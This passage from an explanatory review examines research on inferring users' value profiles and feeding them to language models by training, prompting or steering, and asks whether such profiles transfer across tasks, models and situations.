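These findings show that a ranking of methods obtained with simulated users needs to be checked with people. They don't show that POPI's results are wrong, or in which direction they might be biased. POPI's synthetic personas are also much tidier than Ruth, whose choices may depend on her mood or on a single word. GPT-4o judges whether a reply suits the written persona, but a real user might not like that reply.

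### Preferences are not always values

These systems summarise preferences of every kind, including tone, format and topic. POPI's summary for one simulated child recommends "child-centric language and simple definitions", which describes how to write for the child rather than what the child values. Even "helpfulness" and "honesty" in the experiments by Nam and colleagues are qualities a user wants in a reply, not principles by which the user judges other people's conduct.

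Real users' personas are similar. Ryan and colleagues sorted the personas from Arena into 13 overlapping themes. The most common were analytical depth (93 personas) and structured information (82). "Balanced perspectives" (60) is closer to a value, but only 8 personas came under social and environmental concerns.

Ruth may prefer a short, polite reply to a long, mocking one just because she dislikes long replies. An encoder that learns to mention length could then earn a high reward without learning anything about her values. None of these studies trained an encoder on judgements such as whether a joke is toxic, so although their results make training promising, they don't show that it improves value profiles in the strict sense.

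### Does the summary still describe the person?

A reward for prediction doesn't require a summary to be true or readable. The evidence is mixed on whether training makes summaries less true or less readable.

Wu and colleagues had an automated judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compare summaries from the trained model with summaries from the untrained one. It preferred the trained model's summaries for factual accuracy in 61% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset, and for readability in 62% to 84%. The untrained model sometimes mentioned famous films, such as *The Godfather*, that the person had never rated. The trained model's summaries still contained some invented details and stock phrases. When Wu and colleagues allowed longer summaries, predictions improved but the judge's scores fell, so there is some conflict between better predictions and higher-quality summaries.

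POPI's trained summaries consist almost entirely of common English words, which rules out gibberish but doesn't show that they are accurate. The summary for the Romanian engineer begins "I can answer questions and provide information on a wide range of topics". It describes a chatbot and contains nothing about him. According to Chen and colleagues, the penalty for drifting from the original model makes the encoder return to its usual phrases when the reward is weak.

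Trained summaries had a win rate of 55% on Roleplay, against 39% for untrained ones with the frozen generator. The score without any user information is 50%, so some of this gain may come from summaries no longer misleading the generator, rather than from their describing the user well.

Training the encoder and generator in turn can do more damage. When Chen and colleagues tried this with a 1-billion-weight model on ELIX, the summaries grew from 223 tokens to 2,048, and their win rate with the original generator fell from 53% to 17%. With the generator trained alongside the encoder, it was 55%. The encoder had apparently learned to write summaries suited to that particular generator, a problem Sorensen and colleagues avoided by keeping their generator frozen. This doesn't always happen, as GPT-4o could use the summaries from Nam and colleagues' alternating method.

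Only Ryan and colleagues compared their summaries, or personas, with what users had said about themselves. PRISM's users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. With personas by the 70B model, it found a strong match for 56% of users, but it also found one in 46% to 47% of cases when the statements came from randomly chosen users.

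## Does it work by prompting alone, and how much of the profile should the prompt contain?

Pasting Ruth's profile into a chatbot works to a degree, even without training an encoder or decoder. Models without this training do shift their answers towards the values in a prompt, but they predict a person's ratings less well than trained decoders do. In the main study of written advice, a prompt with a few values chosen to suit the question worked better than one with the whole profile, largely because it also named the values that should take lower priority.

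### Decoders with no training on the dataset

Sorensen and colleagues tested three profile decoders that had no training on the dataset in question. All three are versions of Gemma 2 9B:

- The base model has only learned to continue text.
- The instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests, as chatbots do.
- The averaged model combines the decoders that Sorensen and colleagues had trained on the other five datasets. Those decoders all started from the same base model, so their weights correspond, and each weight in the averaged model is the mean of the five corresponding ones.

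A decoder trained on the dataset itself beat all three untrained decoders. The instruction-tuned model was more accurate than the base model on five of the six datasets, but the base model had lower loss on four. The averaged model matched or beat the base model's loss on all six.

The averaged model's results suggest that part of what a decoder learns in training helps with rating tasks in general. That could be how to use a profile, or just how to spread probability sensibly over a list of permitted answers. Sorensen and colleagues averaged only decoders that use profiles, so the experiment can't separate the two.

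A model can be more accurate than another and still have a higher loss if it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated decoder gives 80% to each of a hundred predictions, about eighty of them are right. For example, two decoders might each predict Ruth's verdicts on 100 replies. One is right 75 times and always gives its prediction 95%, so its average loss is 0.79 nats. The other is right 70 times and always gives 70%, so its loss is 0.61. Giving 50% every time would result in a loss of 0.69, so by this measure the more accurate decoder does worse than chance.

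Sorensen and colleagues attribute the base model's lower loss to better calibration. A base model is probably better calibrated because it learns to match how often each continuation occurs in text, whereas instruction tuning rewards a good reply regardless of the probability the model gives it. The format in which a model stores its numbers can also matter. Gemma 2's usual format rounded the scores of the most likely answers so coarsely that Sorensen and colleagues switched its input and output layers to a more precise format before training.

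Poor calibration hardly matters to a chatbot user who sees only the answer, but it matters a lot to a developer who wants the system to ask Ruth herself whenever it is unsure, because an overconfident decoder would rarely ask.

This test didn't include an untrained decoder that read raw examples, so we can't tell from it whether a profile or the examples would work better with prompting alone. The closest evidence is Ryan and colleagues' comparison, where examples worked better than written personas with a large Llama model, but there was no clear difference with a small one.

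### Finding the relevant lines

A trained decoder can learn which lines of a profile to ignore, but a prompted one has to identify the relevant lines for each item. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this. The study created 288 artificial users by combining 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with 16 combinations of stylistic tastes, such as a liking for short and warm replies. A model had to choose which of two chatbot replies suited the user.

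The best model chose correctly 42% of the time when it was given no information about the user. With the full profile (about 200 statements about values and four about style), its accuracy rose to just under 75%. With only the statements relevant to the question, its accuracy was above 99%.

The last figure is partly a result of the test's design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly when given only the relevant statements. But the full profile contained those same statements, so the drop to 75% shows that models had trouble finding or applying them among the rest. A typical value profile has perhaps a dozen lines, which should distract a model much less than 200 lines would.

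Models also tended to favour style over values when the two pointed to different replies. A profile that includes both Ruth's dislike of contempt and her dislike of long answers could therefore lead a model to choose replies mainly by length.

### Choosing two values out of nineteen

Poole and Jahanbakhsh applied the same idea to written advice. From their questionnaire profiles of 959 Americans, they selected 152 that were as different from one another as possible, with each of the 19 values ranked highest in eight of them. They also had language models write 1,501 first-person dilemmas that each set two values against each other and end by asking for advice. In one, the narrator has won a funded six-month residency to document street vendors, but three older neighbours depend on the narrator for their medication, and the narrator's sister has newborn twins.

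Such conflicts come up in real use, though not often. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests to chatbots, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 that asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values.

Their selection rule multiplies two numbers for each value *v*:

*s*ᵥ = *u*ᵥ × *r*ᵥ

Here *u*ᵥ is the user's questionnaire score, positive for values above the user's own average. A language model reads the question and assigns each value a relevance *r*ᵥ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest products go into the prompt.

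Suppose Ruth has filled in the questionnaire and now asks whether to take a better job abroad or stay near her ageing father. (The scores are invented, and the table leaves out the other 13 values.)

| Value | Ruth's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation of nature | +1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Caring | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Dependability | +0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Self-directed action | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
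| Achievement | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Stimulation | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

The rule picks caring and self-directed action. Nature is Ruth's highest value, but it is irrelevant to the question. Dependability matters more to her than self-directed action does, but the rule excludes it because it is only partly relevant.

The prompt defines the two chosen values and tells the model to give advice consistent with them. It also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores, here achievement and stimulation, as lower priorities. The full-profile prompt instead gives the priority of all 19 values and leaves the model to select the ones relevant to the question.

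To score the advice, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly each reply expressed each value. They then compared the order of the relevant values in the reply with their order in the user's questionnaire, again with Spearman's rank correlation.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
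| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full profile | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |

Selected values worked better than the full profile on all three models, and the full profile worked clearly better than demographics, which were about as good as no user information. For the residency, the model recommended staying at home when it had no user information or only demographics. The user cared most about achievement, self-direction and resources, and the model recommended going when it had either the full profile or the selected values.

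The full profile also seemed to make the two smaller models' reasoning worse. A language model rated the logic of each reply from 1 to 5, and Qwen's replies averaged 4.07 without personalisation, 3.49 with selected values and 2.90 with the full profile. Gemini's replies scored about the same with either kind of profile.

### Why selection helped

Another test by Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggests that the shorter prompt did better because it told the model which values to play down, not because it was shorter. When they removed the clause about lower-priority values, Llama's correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. So two well-chosen values by themselves did as well as all nineteen. The full profile also contains the low-priority values, but it doesn't say which of them are at stake. They tried this only with Llama.

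The scoring also favours selection somewhat, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the same kind of automatic relevance labels to choose the values for the prompt and to decide which values counted towards the score. The prompt with selected values therefore gives the model a hint about which values will be scored. If the labels leave out something that Ruth thinks is at stake, her advice will leave it out too, and the score won't reflect the omission.

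People barely noticed the effect. In a separate check, 51 participants rated how strongly replies expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The targeted values averaged 4.44 in ordinary replies and 4.62 in replies written with selected values, while ratings for other values hardly changed. The check did not include replies written with the full profile.

None of these results shows that users preferred the advice. Someone who values achievement highly might still want to hear the case for staying with their neighbours. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured alignment against questionnaire scores and deliberately did not ask users whether a reply suited them, because their answers would mix alignment with other qualities of the reply.

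The profiles also came from a questionnaire, so the rule would need some adapting for an inferred value profile like Ruth's, whose four lines have no scores to multiply. A model could still pick out the lines relevant to a question, but none of these studies tested this with profiles inferred from ratings. Selecting lines would probably help more with advice, where questions range widely, than with toxicity ratings, where nearly every line of a rater's profile concerns offensive language.

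### Values that models resist

The method worked least well for people who care most about power. With Gemini and the full profile, the correlation was 0.07 for users whose highest value was dominance, meaning power over other people, and 0.31 for those who put tolerance first. Selecting values from the profile raised the correlations to 0.26 and 0.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models are cautious and considerate by default, so values that fit this tendency are easier to bring out.

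Changing the model itself can push it further, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried two ways. The first, activation steering, changes the numbers that a model computes as it writes. For each value, they recorded how these numbers differ between texts that express the value and texts that don't, then added that difference while the model wrote its advice. The second was fine-tuning. They used direct preference optimisation to train a small set of extra weights for each value and left the original weights unchanged.

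| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.541 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 0.343 |
| Activation steering and selected values | 0.478 | 0.543 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.377 | 0.249 |
| Fine-tuning and selected values | 0.522 | 0.593 |

With Llama, adding either fine-tuning or activation steering to the prompt helped a good deal. With Qwen, which already followed the prompt better, fine-tuning helped a little and steering hardly at all, though Poole and Jahanbakhsh had not tuned the steering as carefully for that model. Llama's average score for logic fell from 3.81 with the prompt alone to 3.41 with fine-tuning and 3.16 with steering. Human raters were more lenient than the automatic judge and gave the fine-tuned replies 3.88.

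Both methods require access to the model's internals, so people who use a model through a chat window cannot use them. On this evidence, the methods may be unnecessary for a model that follows instructions well.

### One value in the prompt

The simplest value prompt names a single value. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, had a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. The neutral prompt asked for a short response. The other prompt also named one of ten values and asked for a response that "aligns with the value". They then used an automatic detector to check whether the end of the dialogue, including the new reply, expressed the value. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when replies add or keep the value. It rose from 0.57 with the neutral prompt to 0.83 when the prompt named the value.

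The effect varied widely between values. The detector found self-direction in 367 of the 1,000 dialogues after the neutral prompt and in 842 when the prompt named that value. For conformity, the count rose only from 412 to 514. These counts are rough because the detector was often wrong (its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.66). Abbo and Belpaeme chose an older model without the usual safety training so that guardrails would not interfere. A current chatbot might respond differently, particularly to a value like power.

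Prompting can't raise a value much if the model already expresses it strongly. In Abbo and Belpaeme's test, universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, started at 0.81 and reached 0.93. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports a similar ceiling with prompts that grade a value from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values". When a model strongly endorsed a value by default, as with security, the prompts mostly lowered it. A ceiling doesn't explain the result for conformity, which started low and didn't rise.

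Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, tested whether prompting a model with one value also produces the behaviour that goes with that value in people. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power or tradition, and described the value in one sentence. The models then answered questionnaires about values, charity, helpfulness, personality and everyday habits. Yehudai and colleagues worked out which values went with which behaviours among these simulated people, and compared the pattern with human studies. The average correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.46 to 0.68, depending on the model.

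They also compared stating the value with showing a filled-in values questionnaire, which is close to the choice between a profile and raw examples.

| Model | Stated value | Filled-in questionnaire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.618 | 0.182 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.509 | 0.184 | 0.371 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.629 | 0.612 | 0.659 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.656 | 0.676 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.564 | 0.168 | 0.412 |
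| Average of all seven models | 0.590 | 0.415 | 0.556 |

The stated value did better on average, but Llama 3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B gained about as much from the questionnaire. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3 235B, the largest model, did worst with the questionnaire.

This is weaker support for profiles than it looks. The questionnaires were filled in by a model prompted with the value, so the stated value produced the answers, much like the "true value" in ValuePrism. An encoder would have had to infer that value from the answers. The scores also describe patterns across a simulated population and don't show whether the prompt predicts what any one person would do.

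A single value also describes many people poorly. Yehudai and colleagues cite research in which up to 53% of people had no dominant value. In their simulations of a whole population, the relations between values were closest to those in humans, on average, when they used a model with no value prompt to represent these people.

### When the values conflict

Models readily follow a prompt that tells them which side of a value conflict to take. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models dilemmas such as a government plan for total surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. A model might have to argue as a security official, as a civil-rights activist, or from no particular position. Across the ten models and ten values, replies expressed a value most strongly when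 the prompt favoured it and least strongly when the prompt favoured the opposing side in 93 of 100 cases. The models included some from 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

An unranked value profile gives no direction on which value takes priority when two conflict, as Ruth's tolerance of humour and her objection to belittling remarks can. The studies of single values avoid such conflicts by design. Poole and Jahanbakhsh come closest to an answer, since their clause about lower priorities in effect ranks the values at stake.

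Without a ranking, the model's own priorities probably determine its answer, and these are hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues compared the values that models expressed in a questionnaire and in concrete dilemmas. In the dilemmas, all ten models gave relatively more weight to tradition and to the welfare of people close to them, and nine gave less to conformity and to power. A developer who tested the model only with a questionnaire could therefore misjudge how it would decide Ruth's case.

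### Writing the prompt

For somebody who can't train a model, these studies support a few rules of thumb.

- Use an instruction-tuned model to get a single answer, but don't rely on the probabilities it states until you have compared them with some real ratings. This follows from the split between accuracy and loss that Sorensen and colleagues found.
- If a profile is long or covers many subjects, have a model pick out the lines that bear on the question first. Ghate and colleagues found a large benefit with 200 statements. With a dozen lines on one subject, the benefit may be too small to justify the extra step.
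- Say which value gives way. For Ruth, that could be a line such as "Enjoys dark humour, but not at the expense of somebody who is struggling". The best evidence for this is the test in which Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the lower priorities.
- State a known value in words instead of leaving the model to work it out from questionnaire answers, unless a trial shows that the model can do so. Yehudai and colleagues found that three of the five models in the table above could not do it well.
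- Check the results separately for people whose values run against the model's habits. A good average can hide poor results for users who care most about power, as it did in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study.
- Where a person's ratings are available, hold a few back and try the prompt with the profile, with the raw examples and with both. The test by Sorensen and colleagues leaves open which would win without training, and the answer may depend on the model.

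## Do profiles transfer to other tasks and other models?

A profile written from some of Ruth's toxicity ratings can help predict her other toxicity ratings, and models that had no part in making it can usually use it too. There is much less evidence that it would predict a different kind of judgement, because none of the studies below tested whether a profile made from one kind of judgement predicts the same person's judgements of another kind.

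### Four kinds of transfer

People use "transfer" for at least four claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

- New items: Ruth's profile predicts her ratings of chatbot replies that the encoder never read.
- New raters: a system developed with other people's ratings also works for Ruth.
- A new task: Ruth's profile, written from toxicity ratings, predicts something else about her, such as which charities she would support.
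- A new reader: a different model, with no training on such profiles, can predict from hers.

Sorensen and colleagues held out both ratings and people, so they tested new items and new raters together. They never tested a person's profile from one dataset on another. Their Gemma 2 decoder used profiles written by another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. But it had been trained on such profiles, so its results don't show how well a model without that training would use them. The eight frozen models that used POPI's summaries are better evidence of that.

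Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write summaries that other models could use on many tasks (*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*). Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) predicted national survey results from descriptions of individual respondents (*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how a persona's effects differ between models and between prompts (*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*).

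| Study | New items | New raters | New task, same person | New reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Only a reader trained on the writer's profiles |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, similar people stood in for the same person | Yes |
| Abels and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with no training on anybody | Partly: other topics in one survey, scored by country | Yes |
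| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | No real raters in the main tests | No | Compares persona effects, not profiles |

### Training a writer for many tasks

Liu and colleagues trained their summary-writing model, AlignXplore+, in two stages, starting from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Like POPI's encoder, it describes all kinds of preferences, including taste in films and preferred style of reply, so its summaries are only partly about values.

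For the first stage, the model needed good summaries to imitate. Liu and colleagues had the larger Qwen3-32B produce them in three steps.

- Generate: the model reads a person's history and one later choice, then writes a summary of whatever in the history bears on that choice. It sees both options but not which one the person took. It repeats this for several later choices.
- Validate: the model tries to predict each choice from the summary written for it, and Liu and colleagues discard the summaries that lead to a wrong prediction.
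- Merge: the model combines the remaining summaries into one, which they keep only if it predicts at least 80% of the choices.

Suppose Ruth's later choices involve the bus joke and a blunt review of an essay. One summary would cover her dislike of ridicule and another her acceptance of criticism, and the merged summary would contain both. This procedure includes the check that Sorensen and colleagues' encoder lacks. But Liu and colleagues used only choices that a small trained model could already predict with at least 90% confidence, and they dropped people with too few such choices. The 540,000 training examples therefore overrepresent predictable people.

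The second stage was reinforcement learning. The reward *r*(*P*) for a summary *P* is the probability that a reader gives to the person's real choice after reading it. Because a profile may need updating as a person makes more choices, an early summary *P*₁ also gets credit for the later versions *P*₂ that build on it:

*R*(*P*₁) = *r*(*P*₁) + *γ* × (average of *r*(*P*₂))

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. For an invented example, if an early summary of Ruth scores 0.7, the updates average 0.8 and *γ* is 0.5, the early summary's total is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1. Removing the credit for later versions lowered accuracy on a benchmark of forum comments by 2.6 points when the model updated its summary halfway through the history, and by 1.4 points when it read the whole history at once.

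Liu and colleagues then tested the writer on nine benchmarks. Three involve predicting which news story, book or film a person chose, five involve predicting which reply a person would prefer, and one involves writing a personalised reply. An ordinary Qwen3-8B averaged 75.1% with AlignXplore+ summaries, 72.1% with summaries by the untrained Qwen3-8B, and 73.6% with summaries by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights.

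Only a small part of AlignXplore+'s improvement from training carried over to new kinds of data. Its summaries beat the untrained model's by an average of 6.4 points on the three benchmarks whose data Liu and colleagues had used in training, but by 1.3 points on the other six.

Even that smaller gain is not evidence that a profile works on a new task. In these tests, the writer summarises the people in a new dataset, and the reader predicts the same people's choices in that dataset. If the writer had been trained on data from film fans, Ruth's profile would still come from toxicity ratings and be used to predict toxicity ratings.

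### When the history lacks rejections

Liu and colleagues also removed the rejected options from people's histories, because many real services record only what a person clicked or liked. Predictions about news and books barely changed, and those about films improved. Predictions about replies mostly got much worse, with accuracy falling from 75% to 64% on the forum comments and from 83% to 64% on a test of the level of expertise the person wanted in a reply. Across eight benchmarks, AlignXplore+ summaries still scored 1.6 points higher on average than the untrained model's, but they scored lower on two.

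Two summaries of one forum user suggest why rejections matter. Given a history that included the user's rejections, along with some film choices borrowed from another person, AlignXplore+ wrote that the user prefers serious political analysis to satire. Given only the user's choices, it wrote that the user is comfortable with sarcastic criticism of Donald Trump. The user had picked some mocking comments and rejected others, so both summaries have some basis, but either one alone would give a chatbot misleading guidance on which jokes to make.

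### Changing the reader

Liu and colleagues tested the same summaries with two further models, the older Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They report that AlignXplore+ improved results by 0.76 to 8.70 points, depending on the kind of task and which model read the summary. These gains are over the best summary by another model of similar size, not over the raw history. The low end is doubtful because the paper gives two scores for the rival model's summaries on film choices with Qwen2.5-7B as the reader. The score is 73.20% in the summary of the results and 74.20% in the detailed results. If the detailed figure is right, the 0.76-point gain becomes a small loss.

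The table also compares the trained summaries with the raw history. Each percentage is an average over the eight benchmarks with results for all three readers.

| Reader | Raw history | Summary by untrained Qwen3-8B | Summary by AlignXplore+ | Benchmarks on which AlignXplore+ beat raw history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% | 7 of 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 73.6% | 76.7% | 6 of 8 |
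| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.0% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 3 of 8 |

The trained summaries still outperformed untrained ones with every reader, by 3 to 4.5 points. This is good evidence that their quality doesn't depend on one particular reader.

The summaries' lead over the raw history depends on the reader model. GPT-OSS-20B did better with the raw history on five of the eight benchmarks. The summaries had a higher average only because of one benchmark built from long dialogues, where the model scored 22% with the raw history and 66% with the summary. Without that benchmark, the raw history averages 79.2% and the summaries 78.0%. The smaller models had trouble using raw histories. On three of the tests with two possible answers, Qwen3-8B scored between 38% and 47%, which is worse than guessing. Much of the summaries' advantage with these models may come from avoiding a format they handle badly.

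Raw histories can work better than summaries when the model is trained to use them. Liu and colleagues used a method called TALLRec to fine-tune a Qwen3-8B to predict choices directly from the histories. It did better than their summaries on the long dialogues and on all three recommendation benchmarks, where the gap was 9 to 22 points. The gap was largest on films, which were not part of its training. The summaries did better on the other five benchmarks, including the one that required writing a reply. This fits Sorensen and colleagues' experiments, where trained decoders predicted better from examples, but such a decoder may be of little use for another kind of output.

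### A new task, but not the same person

Liu and colleagues also tested transfer between domains by pairing different people with similar histories, though they describe this as transfer for "the same user". They converted the histories of news readers and forum users into numerical representations, found the 1,000 most similar pairs across the two datasets, and swapped the choices to be predicted within each pair. They then used a summary of the forum user's preferences to predict which news story the news reader had clicked, and the reverse.

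| Method | Forum preferences to news choices | News choices to forum preferences |
|---|---|---|
| TALLRec, from raw history | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| Summary by untrained Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 50.4% |
| Summary by AlignXplore+ | 74.9% | 51.1% |

Guessing would give 50%. With about 1,000 predictions in each direction, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so no result in the right-hand column differs clearly from chance. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that news clicks are too coarse a signal to reveal much about which comments somebody prefers.

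The paper claims an improvement of "up to 14.00%" across tasks, but no two figures in this comparison differ by 14 points. The largest gains are 17.0 points over the untrained Qwen3-8B and 25.0 points over TALLRec.

The 74.9% is surprisingly high. When AlignXplore+ summarised people's own news histories in the main experiment, the reader predicted their choices with only 71.4% accuracy. The test users differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but one wouldn't expect a stranger's forum preferences to predict choices better than a person's own clicks. This may be because AlignXplore+ had trained on more than 200,000 examples from the news dataset and had learned to include phrases that steer a reader towards stories most people click. A control with summaries from randomly chosen forum users would test this. If those also scored nearly 75%, the result would have little to do with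 individual preferences.

Even if the summaries carry personal information, the test shows only that people with similar histories make similar choices. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to simulate transfer by combining existing datasets, which may differ from real use.

### From core values to other survey questions

Abels and colleagues came closer to testing whether values predict answers on other subjects. They used the World Values Survey and a map of cultures based on it. The map has two dimensions, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression.

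The method starts with a real respondent's answers to the questions behind the map. A language model turns each answer into a sentence about the person, and these sentences form a persona. For example, an answer about the importance of religion might become a statement that the person is devout. Given this persona, a model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question that was not used to build it. Averaging these probabilities over many respondents from a country gives a prediction for that country.

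Abels and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the United Kingdom and nine countries from the edges of the cultural map. The questions covered well-being, ethics, religion, social values and politics. Each error is the gap between the predicted and real national average, as a share of the answer scale, and most of the plotted errors are roughly between 10% and 20%.

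For most combinations of model and country, value personas worked better than prompts telling the model to answer as a typical person, a typical person from the country, or someone with a respondent's demographic traits. The improvements were largest for countries that models tend to represent badly, such as Ghana. The models were not fine-tuned to use personas, so the result also supports the claim that descriptions in words work with many models.

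Abels and colleagues also gave the model the survey answers themselves as few-shot examples, and the persona sentences worked substantially better. This shows that a prompted model can make better use of an answer when its implications are spelled out. It is not evidence that summaries help, because each sentence restates a single answer, whereas a value profile compresses the answers and infers a common cause behind them.

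The main limitation is that the score measures how well the method predicts national averages, not individual answers. If Abels and colleagues had swapped the personas of two Ghanaian respondents, both predictions would have been matched to the wrong person, but the national average would have been the same. The method could therefore predict Ghana's average well without predicting any particular Ghanaian's answers well. The new questions also resemble the old ones more than they would in a true change of task, since both sets come from the same survey and include questions about religion and social values.

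The simulated answers also varied much less than people's real answers. Value personas produced more variety than country labels did, but a large gap remained. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature *T*, which flattens the probabilities, but this also moves the average. For instance, if a model gives the answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the average answer is 1.25. Raising *T* from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities to about 59%, 26% and 15%, and the average to 1.55. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction:

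*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × exp(*β* *r*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the original probability of the answer with the value *r*ₖ, *q*ₖ is the new probability, and they choose *β* so that the average stays the same. They set *T* for each question using people's real answers to the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones. But the correction adds variety without any information about who holds the unusual views, so it can't make a persona describe its respondent better.

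### What Zhou and colleagues transferred

Zhou and colleagues found that transfer between models often made predictions worse, but they did not transfer profiles, or even personas, so this is weaker evidence against profile transfer than it looks. Of 42 transfers, 29 made predictions significantly worse and none made them significantly better. In a repeat with independently written questions, 28 of 42 made them significantly worse.

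They first measured how much one attribute changes a model's answers. For example, a model answers a question once as a person who likes risk and once as a person who avoids it. The persona effect is how much the log odds between the two possible answers differ from one persona to the other. They measured this effect for 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open models, each pair being a base model and a version of it with further training.

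Zhou and colleagues then calculated each effect's "gain", the factor by which training had multiplied it. If liking risk shifts the log odds by 0.5 in the base model and by 1.0 in the trained model, the gain is 2. Gains differ between attributes. In one model, OLMo-3, training strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender.

Each of the 42 transfers used the gains from one pair of models to predict how training had changed persona effects in another pair. With one adjustment for overall strength, these predictions were usually worse than those from a single multiplier for all attributes. With two adjustments, none were significantly worse, but in the most precise version of the analysis none were significantly better either.

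The negative result is about whether training changes different models in the same way. Every model received the same persona sentences, and the 42 transfers don't test whether those sentences help any of the models predict a real person better. A profile could work well in two models even if training changed its effect by different amounts in each.

Other experiments in the same paper are more relevant to profiles. In one, Zhou and colleagues predicted the persona effects in one trained model from those in another, after a single adjustment for strength. The median score was 0.47, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than predicting no effect. Predictions from the effects in the target's own base model scored between 0.62 and 0.79. The same persona sentence therefore pushes different models in broadly similar directions, but with many differences in detail.

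A persona's effect can also depend on the wording of the rest of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompt for six trained models while keeping the attributes the same. Without any adjustment, the persona effects under the original wording predicted those under the new wording with a score between 0.69 and 0.81 for five of the models, but only 0.28 for Qwen3. Adjusting the overall strength of the effects raised Qwen3's score to 0.81, so rewording had mainly changed how strongly that model responded to personas.

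Effects also shrank when a trait appeared inside a full description of a fictional person. In base models, a trait had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. Those descriptions could run to thousands of tokens, so a value profile of a dozen lines may lose less of its effect. But Ruth's four lines would probably have less effect than before if someone pasted them into an assistant's long file on her.

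A strong response can still be inaccurate. In a separate comparison with American survey data, models got the direction of differences between demographic groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. Anyone who moves a profile to a new model or prompt should therefore test its predictions there against some of the person's real answers, even though the text needs no conversion.

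### Are people's values stable enough?

The best theoretical reason to expect profiles to transfer between tasks is Schwartz's definition of values as broad goals that apply across situations. If Ruth objects to chatbot replies that mock people because she cares about people's dignity, the same concern should affect how she judges a manager's remark to an employee. The encoder's instruction to write general beliefs depends on something like this being true.

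Research on behaviour supports the theory only in part. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's values with how often they behaved in ways that express those values, as reported by themselves and by people who knew them. The relation was strong for tradition and stimulation, moderate for values such as power and universalism, and weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms weaken the relation. For example, when nearly everyone feels obliged to help a colleague, helping is weak evidence of how much a person values kindness.

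Other psychologists put more weight on the situation. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. The students' type of religious commitment did not predict whether they stopped. The experiment was small, but it shows that a trivial circumstance can matter more than a difference in outlook.

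An older study allows a rough estimate of how far transfer could go. Hartshorne and May (1928), in *Studies in Deceit*, gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal in different settings, and honesty in one setting had an average correlation of only about 0.23 with honesty in another. If every pair of settings has the same correlation *ρ*, the average of a child's behaviour in *k* settings correlates with behaviour in one further setting at

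*kρ* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.23, this gives 0.23 for one setting, 0.41 for nine, and at most 0.48 however many settings there are. More evidence about a person helps, but it can't account for the part of each act that is specific to its setting. The gain comes from sampling different settings, so a hundred toxicity ratings count as only one setting, even though they may describe Ruth's behaviour in it very precisely.

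Ruth's judgements may be steadier across tasks than the children's honesty was, because she is rating texts rather than acting. She loses nothing by calling a joke toxic, and nobody is making her late. But an inferred profile also records rating habits, which are irrelevant to another task.

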